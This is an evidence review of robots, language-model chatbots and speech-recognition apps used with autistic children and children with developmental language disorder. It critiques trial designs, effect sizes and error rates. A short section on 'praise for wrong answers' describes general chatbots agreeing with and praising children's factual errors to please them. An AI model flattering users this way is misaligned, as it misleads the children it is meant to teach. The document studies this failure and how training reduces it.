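In the Yale study, children got better at interacting with people while they had a robot and slipped back after the researchers took it away. In the Qrobot trial, children who kept their robot lost interest in people, while those who gave it up gained interest. If both results are real, the most likely explanation is that children did better when they shared more activities with an adult. The Yale robot came with half an hour of play with a caregiver almost every day, which probably stopped when the robot was removed. Children could use Qrobot alone, and many parents took its place once it was put away.

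The teams also measured different things, a skill (joint attention) and something closer to a desire (social motivation), so both results could be true of the same child. For example, a boy could become quicker to notice where his mother is looking and still prefer the robot's company to hers.

The limits on use may matter as well. The Yale system allowed one session a day of at most 30 minutes, and its games trained particular social skills. Qrobot offered stories and quizzes whenever a child asked, and the researchers told families to use it as they normally did. A robot that is always available has far more opportunity to replace other people, especially for a child who finds people tiring. The children also differed. Those in the Yale study were somewhat older, were new to their robot, and all had nonverbal IQs of at least 70.

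A trial could separate the effect of the robot from that of the parent's time. Researchers would recruit families who already own a robot and randomly decide whether each family keeps it and, independently, whether a parent spends an extra half-hour a day playing with the child. If shared time explains both studies, the children who get it should improve whether or not they keep the robot. If the robot itself turns children away from people, those who keep it should do worse than those who don't, even with the extra half-hour. About 130 children would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation from either the robot or the extra playtime, provided that someone other than the parents scored the results.

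### What 304 studies add

*Robots for Autism Therapy*, the review by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, found only limited evidence of lasting benefits with people, partly because few researchers have looked for them with strong methods. In a longer account of the evidence, *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy* (2025), Ramnauth counts 19 randomised trials among the 304 studies, or about 6%. Early researchers often worked with fewer than five participants and measured things like eye contact during the session. Autistic children can be highly sensitive to anything new, so a child's first reaction to a robot is a poor guide to how the child will respond once used to it.

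More recent studies have done better, and some report that children remembered what a robot had taught them. In one that Ramnauth describes, autistic children learned words from a robot that adapted to their emotions, and they retained the words better than a control group did. But a child can remember a word without using it with classmates. The Dutch trial of pivotal response treatment, with children aged 3 to 8, comes closer to showing whether gains carry over to people. Twelve weeks after treatment ended, the robot group's lead in parents' ratings had grown, although a therapist had run the sessions.

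Ramnauth calls the Yale home study "compelling evidence of generalization". That is too strong, because the study was small, had no control group, and found a gain that faded. Scassellati, who led the study, supervised Ramnauth's dissertation. The published review, which they wrote with Shic, is more cautious.

Most participants in the reviewed studies could speak and needed relatively little support, so there is little evidence on carry-over in minimally verbal children. Because every study involved autistic participants, the review doesn't show whether gains carry over for children with DLD. Ramnauth also found no studies of robot-led therapy at home in which people could start a session whenever they liked. Children use consumer robots this way, so the Qrobot trial, despite its faults, is closer to ordinary family life than most earlier research.

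### Robots designed to hand children over to people

Some designers try to build carry-over into the activity, so that a child cannot finish it without talking to another person. In the Yale game Rocket, the child builds a rocket on a touchscreen while the caregiver looks away. The screen then clears, and the child has to explain the design well enough for the caregiver to rebuild it. They win if the two rockets match, and then they swap roles. The robot keeps time and encourages them, but the important conversation is between the child and the adult. If a girl says "Put the red one on" and her father picks up the wrong red piece, she finds out at once that he doesn't know what she knows.

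In another approach, children teach the robot. Ramnauth describes a game in which pairs of children hid toys and taught a robot where to find them by telling it whether each guess was right. The robot said when it was unsure, so the children could see why it was making mistakes and adjust their teaching. The game gives two children a shared task and something to talk about. It is also technically harder, because a robot that deals with several people has to work out who is speaking and to whom.

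There is some evidence that a robot can help in this middle position. Scassellati and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic children behaved more sociably towards an adult when the third partner was a robot than when it was a tablet game or a second adult. But the robot was again present, so this doesn't show that the gains last once it is gone.

Meng and colleagues recommend that robots guide children towards caregivers and other children, and gradually do less. An activity might end with the robot asking the child to tell his mother what he noticed about a face, or to ask his brother how he is feeling. If the robot uses slow breathing to help a child calm down, a parent could take over the exercise after a minute or two. This might preserve some of the relief from anxiety without making the robot its only source. Parents could also report each week whether the child had used a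 skill with a person.

A fading plan for a boy who is learning to ask follow-up questions might go like this:

1. For two weeks, the robot suggests a question whenever he gets stuck in a conversation with his father.
2. For the next two weeks, it waits ten seconds before it suggests anything, and sessions drop from five a week to three.
3. In the fifth week, it only starts the conversation and then stays silent.
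4. In the sixth week, his father puts it away, and a teacher who doesn't know about the plan counts the questions he asks other children at lunch.

If he asks no more than he did before the plan began, he needs a different kind of practice, perhaps with another child.

Meng and colleagues did not test their recommendations because they could not change how Qrobot behaves. The Yale team tested a whole system and acknowledges that it cannot separate the robot's contribution from that of the games, the screen or the caregiver. To find out whether the handover itself works, researchers could give every family the same robot, games and amount of time with a parent, and randomly choose which robots send the child to a person at the end of each activity. They would then remove all the robots and have someone observe the children at school a month later. If both groups behaved alike, the handover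 would have added nothing to the practice, and designers would have to find another way to make the gains carry over.

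## Can language-model chatbots teach conversation?

Unlike most of the robots tested so far, a chatbot built on a language model can respond to whatever a child says. This makes practice more like real conversation, but it also makes the teaching harder to control. One small trial suggests that such a chatbot can improve how autistic teenagers and adults reply when a person shares good or bad news. Developers of systems for younger children have mostly tested them on simulated children and written records of therapy sessions.

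### How a general chatbot becomes a coach

The easiest way to adapt a chatbot is to write instructions that the model receives before it replies. In *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025) told their model that it was a robot supporting a parent and child who were frustrated by a timed LEGO game, and that it should keep its answers short and always end with something to do. Developers can also add worked examples. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues describe doing this for the chatbot Noora. They had a language model imitate users with different personalities, picked out the replies that were hardest to judge, and wrote the feedback they wanted for each. The model then followed these examples when giving feedback on new replies.

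Another method gives the model a library of teaching material. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2025) describes a web program in which the user role-plays a situation, such as ordering food, and then asks for feedback. The program searches a set of documents on autism therapy for passages close in meaning to the conversation, and the model uses them to write its comments. A clinician can correct the library without retraining the model, but the model can still fail to follow a passage, for example by writing long sentences when the passage recommends short ones.

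Further training changes the model itself. For *ASD-iLLM*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 64 hours of conversation between 20 clinicians and 74 autistic children in China. The children were about five years old on average, with the language of three- or four-year-olds. Cleaning the transcripts left 287 dialogues. The researchers had GPT-4.1 imitate each one on 27 topics, for a total of 8,035 dialogues, so about 96% of the collection was synthetic.

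The researchers trained several small models to produce the clinician's next line. To save computing power, they kept each model's original numbers fixed and trained a small correction to them. For example, a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers has 16 million entries, but its correction can be made by multiplying a 4,000-by-8 table by an 8-by-4,000 table, which together have only 64,000 numbers to train.

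The few real dialogues improved the model far more than their share of the collection suggests. The untrained model scored 12.7 on a 100-point measure of how closely its wording matched the clinicians'. The score rose to 17.1 after training on 7,843 synthetic dialogues, to 17.2 after training on just 192 real and 189 synthetic ones, and to 18.7 after training on the full collection.

The most elaborate method chooses a teaching strategy before it chooses any words. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance*, built a program called ASDAgent that works in four steps:

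1. It classifies the child's last response as relevant, irrelevant, a repetition or silence.
2. It picks one strategy, such as giving an instruction, offering partial help, giving the full answer, praising the child, or pausing.
3. It writes words for that strategy only.
4. It checks the words and deletes any that belong to a different strategy.

The program repeats the last three steps until it selects a pause, which gives the child a turn. It must pause after an instruction, so that the child gets one question at a time. In one example, the topic is the weather and the child says "Daytime". The program's first draft acknowledges this but adds a question about the weather during the day. The check removes the question, and the program then offers partial help by asking whether it looks sunny or likely to rain. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the check changed about 24% of replies, so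 instructing the model without checking its replies would often have failed.

### One exchange with Noora

In one exercise, Noora might show the statement "My current job is too stressful" and read it aloud. The user marks the statement as positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply. If the user answers "Well mine isn't", the feedback begins "Warm, but not quite there" and explains that the answer may sound uncaring. It then suggests a reply that expresses sympathy and asks whether the speaker is looking for a new job. If the user says "I'm sorry to hear that, is there anyone you could talk to?", confetti falls on the screen and Noora praises the user for showing concern and making a useful suggestion.

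Koegel's team supplies the suggested reply, and the model writes only the comments. These comments are more specific than the feedback most people would give. For example, a classmate who feels snubbed may just walk away without explaining why.

Some of the wording would not suit a younger child well. "Warm" is a figure of speech from a guessing game, and an autistic child may take it literally. The user also reads that they may not seem to care "about me", as if the program had a job and feelings. Turkle's objection to pretend empathy therefore applies even to this short exercise. "Your friend might think you don't care" would teach the same lesson without the pretence.

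### The Noora trial

Koegel and colleagues compared 15 autistic people who used Noora with 15 on a waiting list. The participants were aged 11 to 35, averaging about 18. All could hold a 20-minute conversation, but on a first test they gave suitable replies to no more than 60% of emotional remarks. The Noora group was asked to answer ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks, or 200 in total. Twelve of the 15 answered at least 259, while one answered only 55.

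Before and after the four weeks, a specialist in autism talked with each participant by video for about 20 minutes. The specialist included at least five remarks that called for sympathy or shared pleasure, such as one about waking up with a bad headache. "Oh no!" or "Bummer" counted as a suitable reply to bad news, but "Uh huh" or a change of subject did not. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the specialist did not know whether the participant had used Noora.

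In live conversation with a person, the share of suitable replies rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waiting-list group. Many robot studies never tested live conversation with a person.

It is less certain how much of this improvement Noora caused. The Noora group started 12 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Comparing the two groups' gains gives an effect size of about d = 1.4, which is very large. Comparing only their final scores gives about 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 1.3. The true effect probably lies somewhere between the two estimates. The paper also reports that the Noora group gained 37.7 points on average, but the group's average scores before and after differ by 34.3 points. Dropouts can't explain the discrepancy, because there were none.

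The random assignment is a bigger problem. Because of a technical fault, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that did not call for empathy. The researchers removed these participants, recruited ten others and matched them to the waiting-list group in order of arrival, apparently without randomizing again. Two-thirds of the Noora group therefore joined after the original draw, and they may have differed in motivation or ability. The removed participants would have made a useful comparison group, because they had practised with the same chatbot on less relevant material.

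The trial also cannot show that a language model was needed. A printed set of statements with sample answers might have worked just as well. Researchers could test this by giving one group Noora and another group the same statements and sample answers without the personal feedback.

Participants already judged about 93% of Noora's statements correctly as positive, neutral or negative, so most could recognise the feeling. One participant gave suitable replies to 88% of the first 50 statements in the program but had managed only 20% in the first live conversation. This person evidently knew what to say in an exercise but rarely said it in conversation. After practising with Noora, the same person scored 100% in the live test. For users like this, Noora may mainly build a habit of responding, which would be useful but a smaller achievement than teaching someone to understand other people's feelings.

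The live test was also fairly close to the exercises. A sympathetic specialist made clear emotional remarks and waited for an answer, which classmates often don't do. The researchers did not test the participants again weeks later, and the published averages combine teenagers with adults, so we can infer little from them about how an 11-year-old would do, and nothing about younger children. A few participants made grammatical errors, and Noora sometimes marked their whole reply wrong even when people thought it kind. A child with developmental language disorder (DLD) who said "Sorry him falled" could be marked down for her grammar even though she had done what the exercise was meant to teach.

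### Three interns in a hospital

A second study tested Noora in a workplace. Dolan reports that three autistic interns aged 19 to 22 used it before or after their hospital shifts, three days a week. Job coaches made remarks to the interns during the day, such as one about a mistake at work, and recorded their replies.

The researchers started the three interns at different times. If each improved only once his own practice began, the practice would be a more likely cause than a change at the hospital that affected all three. The first intern rose from about 50% suitable replies to between 75% and 100%, and the second from about 29% to consistently high scores. The third, who had given mostly brief, literal answers, improved markedly once he could speak to Noora instead of typing, and eventually reached 90%.

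This is better evidence of carry-over than a video call with a stranger, because the interns replied to people they dealt with at work. But there were only three interns, and the coaches who made the remarks also recorded the answers, so their expectations may have affected the scores. The third intern's experience suggests that typed chats with a chatbot can make the conversation skills of someone who finds typing hard look weaker than they are. Spoken chats could have the same problem, since speech recognition makes more errors with children than with adults.

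### Systems aimed at younger children

No randomised trial appears to have tested a language-model conversation coach with autistic children under 11. The Qrobot trial, with children aged 5 to 9, tested taking a robot away. The pooled analysis of 66 studies included only a few results from generative AI robots, and those were not specific to autism. Koegel's group is still recruiting families for a study of its first-words app, according to Dolan.

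The table shows how developers have tested five other systems, some for autistic children and some for the adults around them.

| System | Who used it in the test | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| ASD-iLLM | A simulated child | Three clinicians, plus automatic scores |
| ASDAgent | A simulated child, plus transcripts of real sessions | Clinicians and other language models |
| Glitter | 11 practitioners who work with autistic children | The practitioners |
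| SocialWise | 34 autistic adults aged 18 to 34 | The users |
| MiRo-E robot | Two girls aged 10, one autistic and one with ADHD, each with a parent | Researchers, from recordings and interviews |

In all five tests together, only one autistic child talked to the machine.

To test ASD-iLLM, Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o play an autistic child. At each turn, the program randomly chose whether the simulated child would stay silent, repeat the clinician's last word, answer correctly or answer wrongly. Three clinicians then rated the conversations from 0 to 4. For simple, clear language, ASD-iLLM scored 2.9 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.6. Real clinicians scored 3.8, but in sessions with real children, so the comparison is not quite fair. More importantly, the simulated child cannot learn, so the test could measure how much the model talks like a clinician but not whether using it would help a real child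 talk better.

ASDAgent's simulated child is more realistic. The researchers modelled it on records of 83 autistic children, and it can interrupt. Lai and colleagues also report results from "real autism intervention", but the program only wrote replies to transcripts of past sessions. Its strategies matched the clinicians' about 73% of the time on one measure and nearly 80% by the paper's headline figure. A bad choice could not affect the child's next line, which was always what the child had said to the human clinician.

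ASDAgent would also be slow in conversation. Even by the lower of two measures, it took an average of about 12 seconds to reply with a smaller model and 18 with a larger one. Li and colleagues point out that people usually reply within about a third of a second. A four-year-old might not wait that long for an answer. The researchers recommend the program for training and advising therapists, and warn against using it unsupervised.

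*Glitter* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026), a study led partly from Duke Kunshan University in China, describes an animated assistant that answers practitioners' questions about children's behaviour. The assistant draws on a library of 20 common problems, 51 ABA strategies and 334 sample questions and answers, which three licensed practitioners checked. Over a week, 11 practitioners used it to solve problems as they arose, compare its advice with their own methods and prepare lessons. They found it useful but had trouble wording their questions. The study did not measure whether children's behaviour or communication changed.

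Teachers can also use generative AI to prepare speaking lessons. In *LingoLift*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that their program saved preparation time at a special school and that autistic pupils made progress. The children still had a teacher to talk to, who could catch the AI's mistakes before they reached a child.

SocialWise lets users practise without a therapist, but its only test was with adults. They rated its helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, and all said they would recommend it. Half named less anxiety in real conversations as a benefit. However, Tang required them to do only one role-play before answering, so their answers are better read as first impressions than as evidence that later conversations went well.

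The MiRo-E robot, which looks like a small animal, was meant to calm parents and children during a difficult LEGO game in which one person could see the plan and the other could touch the bricks. Researchers watched from outside the room and triggered the robot when they saw signs of stress. It might then lead a breathing exercise or prompt them to stroke it. Both girls turned to the robot for support and called it a friend. Both parents said they paid more attention to their daughters' feelings afterwards, and the autistic girl's father said he had begun to praise her more.

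With two families and no comparison group, the study can show only that such a session is possible. It also revealed problems that tests with a simulated child would have missed. The autistic girl was distracted by the robot even when it was on standby. At one point she answered when the robot was supposed to be talking to her father, and it kept addressing him because it could not tell their voices apart. For autistic children, Li and colleagues recommend ending a turn with a clear instruction instead of an open question.

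### Long and complicated replies

A child who has trouble following speech needs short replies, and general chatbots tend to write long ones. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, measured replies in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Before clinical training, one model's replies averaged 27 tokens, and a third had at least 30. After training on the ASD-iLLM dialogues, the average was under 10 tokens, and only 2% of replies had at least 30.

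Short replies can still be hard to follow. A chatbot may ask two questions at once or go off topic, which is why ASDAgent checks for both. Idioms are hard to detect by counting words. A developer could have clinicians mark unclear phrases in a sample of replies, but asking children what they thought the phrases meant would be more informative.

### Praise for wrong answers

Developers train general chatbots to please their users, so the chatbots often agree when they should not. If a five-year-old says a banana is blue, a chatbot might praise his imagination and talk about blue fruit. A clinician using applied behavior analysis (ABA) would withhold praise, repeat or simplify the question, and perhaps offer a choice between blue and yellow.

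Lai and colleagues tested three language models on 182 invented children's replies, half of them factually wrong and half off topic. An autism specialist judged that the models handled only 30% to 35% of the replies properly before training on clinical dialogues, and 57% to 65% after. Even the trained models often went along with the child's error or change of topic.

The researchers then showed the models pairs of good and bad replies and trained them to prefer the good ones. The usual method lowers the chance of every word in the bad reply. If the bad reply is "Yes, blue! What else is blue?" and the good one is "What colour is a banana?", the model may also become less likely to ask "What" questions, even though the good reply is one. In these tests, the usual method sometimes made the models repeat themselves. The researchers' version gives twice the normal weight to words that differ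 between the two replies and half to words they share. Models trained this way handled 89% to 93% of cases properly. A child who gave ten wrong or off-topic answers in a session would still get about one bad response.

Half of this score depends on one theory of teaching, applied behavior analysis (ABA). The researchers counted it as a failure if the model followed the child to a new topic, but a clinician using pivotal response treatment, which follows the child's interest, might do so deliberately. If a boy in a pretend fruit shop asks for a Coke, steering him back to the grapes is good ABA practice, but pretending to sell him the Coke might produce a better conversation. A high score therefore shows that the model follows ABA rules, but not whether it helps children talk.

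### One right reply where several would do

Noora accepts a range of replies to bad news, but it is sometimes too strict. When it said it had been feeling stressed, one participant replied, "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Noora marked this wrong because the reply shifted attention to the participant. Two human raters thought the reply was fine, and many people show sympathy by mentioning a similar experience.

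The raters checked 300 of Noora's judgements, about half of them rejections, and disagreed with 45 (15%). In the examples Koegel and colleagues give, Noora rejected good replies. If all 45 disagreements were of this kind, about 30% of Noora's rejections in the sample were wrong. The trial ended in 2024 and used GPT-4, so a current model might judge better. Still, a child can't tell which corrections to ignore, and an anxious child may stop using a natural phrase after one mistaken rejection.

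Even correct feedback can make users' replies formulaic. The improved replies that Koegel and colleagues quote mostly express sympathy and then ask a question, such as whether an injured dog is feeling better. This is a good default, but someone who answers every misfortune this way may sound rehearsed, even though the trial's scoring would count each reply as a success. A better exercise might show three different good replies and let the child choose one that sounds like them. Whether models unfairly favour non-autistic conversation when judging replies is a separate problem.

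ASD-iLLM's automatic scores have a related weakness. They are higher when a model uses the same words as the clinician in the recording, so an equally good question worded differently scores lower.

### A partner who never misunderstands

Noora's statements are clear, complete and separate. Users know when to answer, can take as long as they like, and are asked about the feeling in the statement before they reply. Conversation with classmates is less orderly, which is the usual objection to practising with predictable machines. Children also have to notice when they have been misunderstood and try again, and they can't learn this from exercises with a perfectly clear partner.

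The mistakes conversational AI makes are often unlike people's. The MiRo-E robot, for example, talked over its partners and mixed up who was speaking. A child might learn to wait for the robot's microphone, which would be little help in talking with people.

The Chinese researchers gave their simulated children silences, irrelevant remarks and interruptions so that the chatbot would face a realistic partner. Children could also benefit from practising with an imperfect partner. Once a child can reply to clear statements, the chatbot might occasionally pick up the wrong red brick, ask what the child means, or change the subject halfway through. It would need to do this deliberately and sparingly, since too many misunderstandings could put the child off talking. Researchers could randomly assign children to the clear or imperfect version, then have an observer count how often each child clears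 up a classmate's misunderstanding.

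## Practising speech and language with AI

Speech and language practice for children with a speech sound disorder or developmental language disorder (DLD) depends on how accurately software recognises what they say, including their errors. Software that teaches speech has to detect a lisp, and software that teaches grammar has to detect that a child said "falled" instead of "fell". A chatbot that coaches conversation can miss the lisp as long as it recognises the words. Speech recognition is still less accurate for young children than for adults. So far, the most encouraging results come from older children and teenagers who practised one sound after a clinician had shown them how to make it.

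### How software judges a sound

In most pronunciation apps, the word the child is trying to say is set in advance. For example, if an app shows a picture of a key and a four-year-old says "tea", the target word is "key".

1. The app looks up the sounds in "key", a k followed by an ee.
2. It cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and works out which slices best fit each expected sound. Engineers call this alignment.
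3. For the slices matched to the k, a model estimates how probable each speech sound is. It might give k a probability of 0.15 and t a probability of 0.75.
4. The app compares the expected sound with the most probable one. A common score is ln(0.15 / 0.75) ≈ −1.6, where 0 would mean that k was the best match.
5. It compares the score with a cut-off. If the cut-off is −1, the k counts as wrong. Because t was the most probable sound, the app can also tell what the child said instead.
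6. It turns the result into feedback, such as a cross, two stars out of five, or a reminder to make the sound at the back of the mouth.

A stricter cut-off catches more errors but also rejects more good attempts. Alignment works less well when a child adds a sound. In an example from *K‑Function* (2025), a child says "p-bird" for "bird". The expected word has no p, so a simple app may mark the b as wrong.

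Some models transcribe the sounds in a recording without being given the word the speaker was expected to say. *KidSpeak* (2025) describes a test of one such model on recordings of a four-year-old boy who pronounced g as d, so "gore" sounded like "door". The transcripts reflected the improvement in his speech after therapy, but recordings of one boy aren't enough to measure how often the model is right.

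### How well software hears children

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the child said. The rate can exceed 100%. In *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz give the example of a child who said "firetruck", which the software transcribed as "why do not you wear", an error rate of 500%. They put the error rates of leading systems at 40% to 80% for children and under 10% for adults. The winners of the 2026 competition they describe reduced the rate for children to about 19%.

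The organisers then retrained the winning models on more data. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives the new error rates by age:

| Age | Words wrong | Speech sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 36% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 32% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 21% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 16% |

The word model is about as accurate with teenagers as good systems are with adults, but it gets nearly one word in three wrong with children at the age when many first see a speech therapist.

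The two columns come from models built for different tasks. The word model transcribes the words a child meant, so "eye doh-noh" becomes "I don't know". This suits a chatbot, but a speech therapist needs to know which sounds the child made. The winning word models used a language model to help guess words from context, which gave no clear advantage in transcribing sounds. A talking toy that recognises a child's words well may therefore be poor at assessing the child's speech. But checking the pronunciation of a known word is easier than transcribing speech without knowing the words in advance, so a pronunciation app may do better than the right-hand column suggests.

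Other sources report a smaller gap between children and adults. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* reports that the best systems have error rates of about 5% for adults and 11% to 18% for children. In preschool classrooms, a system described in *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) got 12% of words wrong for adults and 18% for children aged 3 to 5, after other software had identified who was speaking. Error rates depend heavily on the children's ages, the background noise and what the children are saying, so a developer's figure may not apply to a particular child at home.

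Speech recognition software has more trouble with disordered speech. *Finding My Voice* (2025) reports a word error rate of 84% on recordings of children with speech sound disorders. The rate was so high partly because the children were saying lists of unconnected words, which gave the software no context. When the researchers rebuilt the recordings with clearer pronunciation, the rate was still 49%. In recordings of autism assessments, *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports more errors for children with more marked signs of autism, both among those aged 8 or under and among older children.

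Software trained only on adult speech may not register that a child has spoken. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026), one such model left out nearly 18% of the children's speech sounds. A child who says a word correctly and gets no response may think she said it wrong.

### What mistakes do to practice

Suppose a boy who is learning to say the k sound makes 100 attempts and gets 40 wrong. His speech app catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 20% of the good attempts. It corrects him 44 times, 32 times when he was wrong (80% of 40) and 12 times when he was right (20% of 60). It accepts the other 56 attempts, 8 of which were wrong.

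More than a quarter of the corrections are mistaken, and the boy can't tell which. He may change a k he pronounced correctly, or decide that the game is unfair and stop trying. He also learns from the 8 errors the app accepts that he can say "tea" for "key".

The balance changes as he improves, even if the app stays equally accurate:

| Wrong attempts out of 100 | Corrections | Mistaken corrections | Accepted attempts | Errors accepted |
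|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 40 | 44 | 12 | 56 | 8 |
| 10 | 26 | 18 | 74 | 2 |

When the child starts practising, half of the app's praise is for errors. Once the child gets nine in ten attempts right, about 70% of the app's corrections are mistaken, because there are so many good attempts it could wrongly reject. An app could reduce this problem by becoming more lenient as a child improves, or by giving no feedback when its confidence is low.

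### Practice apps for speech sounds

The Swedish game Pop2TalkNordic gave much worse feedback than the app in this example. Strömbergsson, Edlund and colleagues (2025), in *Self‐Supervised App‐Based Speech Training for Children With Speech Sound Disorder*, asked four children aged 4 to 6 to play it at home for three weeks. The game plays a word several times, asks the child to say it, and awards one to five stars. It gave only one star to 56% of attempts where the child got the target sound right, and to 57% of attempts where the child got it wrong. It gave five stars slightly more often for wrong attempts (16%) than for right ones (12%).

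The game's makers did not design it for children with speech sound disorders, and they trained its scoring on ratings of whole words. A therapist working on the k sound would ignore a mistake elsewhere in the word, but the game could lower the child's score for it.

None of the four children clearly improved. One got slightly better at words in the game but worse at words that were not in it. The stars may not be the only reason, because the children played for only 7 to 9 minutes at a time instead of 15 and said 7 to 14 words per session. One boy tried the same word 16 times in one session, and his attention wandered until he was laughing through his attempts. All four children said they liked getting stars, so a child's enjoyment of feedback doesn't show that it is accurate.

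People also disagree about children's speech. Two listeners gave different judgements on about 21% of a sample of recordings from the game. But a therapist who isn't sure can watch the child's mouth or ask the child to repeat the word.

Strömbergsson and colleagues also describe two more successful studies of SayBananas!, an Australian app. Speech became more accurate in 10 children who used the app for eight weeks and, to a lesser extent, in 45 who used it for four. In both studies, parents took part in the practice, so they could help when the app made a mistake.

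There is better evidence for ChainingAI, a program from Syracuse University for people who still have trouble with the English r. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Speech Therapy for /ɹ/* (2024) reports a study of five participants aged 10 to 19. A clinician gave each participant an introductory session, according to Syracuse Speech Production Lab's *Leveling Up Your Critical Thinking Part 2* (2024). Each of the nine further sessions consisted of ten minutes of preparation followed by up to 30 minutes of practice with the program. Blinded expert listeners judged that all five participants had improved on words they had not practised. For four of the five, the program's judgements matched clinicians' judgements about as well as clinicians' judgements match one another.

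ChainingAI had an easier task than the Swedish game because it judged only one sound, in older speakers who could already make that sound with help. The study did not compare the program with the same drills led by a person, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. A second trial, with 26 children aged 9 to 17, was still recruiting in January 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *AI-Enhanced Speech Therapy for School-Age Children with Residual Speech Sound Disorders*.

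In *Improving Articulation via AI‑Assisted Speech Practice in Children*, Conner (2026) randomly assigned 23 children aged 6 to 17 to online speech therapy with or without AI practice at home. All had eight sessions with a clinician. Accuracy on the s and r sounds improved by 35.8% in the AI group and 27.5% in the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (g = 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −11.3 to 28.1 percentage points). Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the AI group had extra practice and a parent with a list of words might have achieved the same.

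A trial would need about 240 children to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Tundra Space's *Genesis* lists a trial of Jessica, an AI helper from Better Speech, with a planned 120 children aged 5 to 17. A trial with 120 children would have about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

### The NAO trial with minimally verbal children

In *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children*, Di Cara, La Fauci and colleagues (2025) studied speech therapy for 37 minimally verbal autistic children aged 4 to 12 in Messina, Italy. They randomly assigned 18 to standard therapy and 19 to therapy in which a NAO robot assisted the therapist. Both groups had 12 weekly sessions of 45 minutes. The robot asked questions, made gestures and played games such as identifying objects on a screen, while the therapist guided the child and reinforced suitable answers. The assessors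 did not know which children had worked with the robot.

The main result is that "159 ± 49% more children" improved with the robot, averaged across the language test's 12 scores for skills such as naming objects and understanding sentences. For each score, the researchers compared the share of children in each group who improved at all. On average, this share was about 2.6 times as large in the robot group. This is an unusual way to report a language test, and it counts a child who named one more object the same as a child who named twenty more.

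The statistical test is a bigger problem. It compared 12 pairs of percentages, one pair for each score, rather than 37 children. The robot group did better on all 12 scores, and whenever that happens the test gives

p = 2 / 2¹² ≈ 0.0005,

whether the trial had 37 children or 3,700. The paper's p-value (below 0.001) is therefore little guide to whether other children would benefit. The scores also overlap, since one of them is a total of two others, and a few children who were already progressing quickly could raise several scores at once.

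The evidence looks less certain when we count the children who improved. If 11 of 19 children improved on a score with the robot and 4 of 18 without it, the proportion improving would be about 160% higher with the robot, and the difference would be barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.045). If the numbers were 8 of 19 and 3 of 18, the increase would be almost as large, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). Average scores for each group would have been more informative.

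The children in the robot group also made more requests, up from 6.8 in the first session to 16.7 in the last. But the researchers did not count requests in the other group, and the robot group's count included requests that the therapist had prompted. They did not test whether children made more requests at home or whether the gains lasted.

The trial's registration raises further doubts. The researchers registered it after they had begun enrolling children. MedPath's *Promoting Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children with Social Robot* gives a target of 100 children and lists other main outcomes that the paper does not report, including children's behaviour and parents' quality of life. According to a trial listing on Syfrah, the language test is meant for preschoolers, but the children in Messina were 7.7 years old on average. Using it with older children who have few words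 is reasonable, but it makes their scores harder to compare with those of other children their age.

### Developmental language disorder

Most controlled research on software for children with DLD has tested programs that cannot hold a conversation. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Intervention in Children With Developmental Language Disorder*, reviewed 13 studies of 961 children, with average ages from about 3 to 11. Eight were randomised trials, and the newest study was from 2022. The reviewers could not tell whether such programs improve language, and found less evidence for speaking than for listening.

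The most studied program, Fast ForWord, trains children to tell sounds apart and follow spoken sentences. In some studies, children used it for 100 minutes every weekday for six weeks. In two randomised trials, it added nothing to conventional therapy. In two other studies, children became more accurate at the program's grammar exercises but did no better on standard tests of understanding grammar. Autistic children's gains with robots can likewise fail to carry over to people.

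A robot could give a child who makes errors such as "him falled" more chances to speak. In an eight-week study (Spitale, 2022), therapists used either a physical or a virtual robot with 20 children with language impairments. The children's language improved in both groups. Those who paid more attention to the physical robot were more likely to improve, but this may be because children who find language easier also find it easier to pay attention. The study had no comparison group without a robot, and the therapists remained sceptical that the robot worked.

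Robots with language models are at an earlier stage. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) proposes using one to teach grammar to preschoolers with language difficulties, and notes that robots already struggle to take turns in games with several players. Tundra Space also lists a randomised trial of the NAO robot with 50 children aged 4 to 5 who have developmental language disorder, which was due to finish in April 2026.

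### The National AI Institute for Exceptional Education

The largest American programme in this area is the National AI Institute for Exceptional Education at the University at Buffalo, which received a five-year federal grant of $20 million in 2023. *AI to screen for language and speech disorders among children* (Nealon, 2025) describes one kind of test the institute wants AI to help with, in which a five-year-old hears a sentence through headphones and repeats it word for word. The test is useful only if the software records the child's errors without correcting them. *AI institute shows NSF, IES how it's building education tools* (Dinki, 2026) reports the same problem with children's handwriting samples. The institute's software at first corrected their grammar and spelling, so the researchers had to develop models that left the mistakes in.

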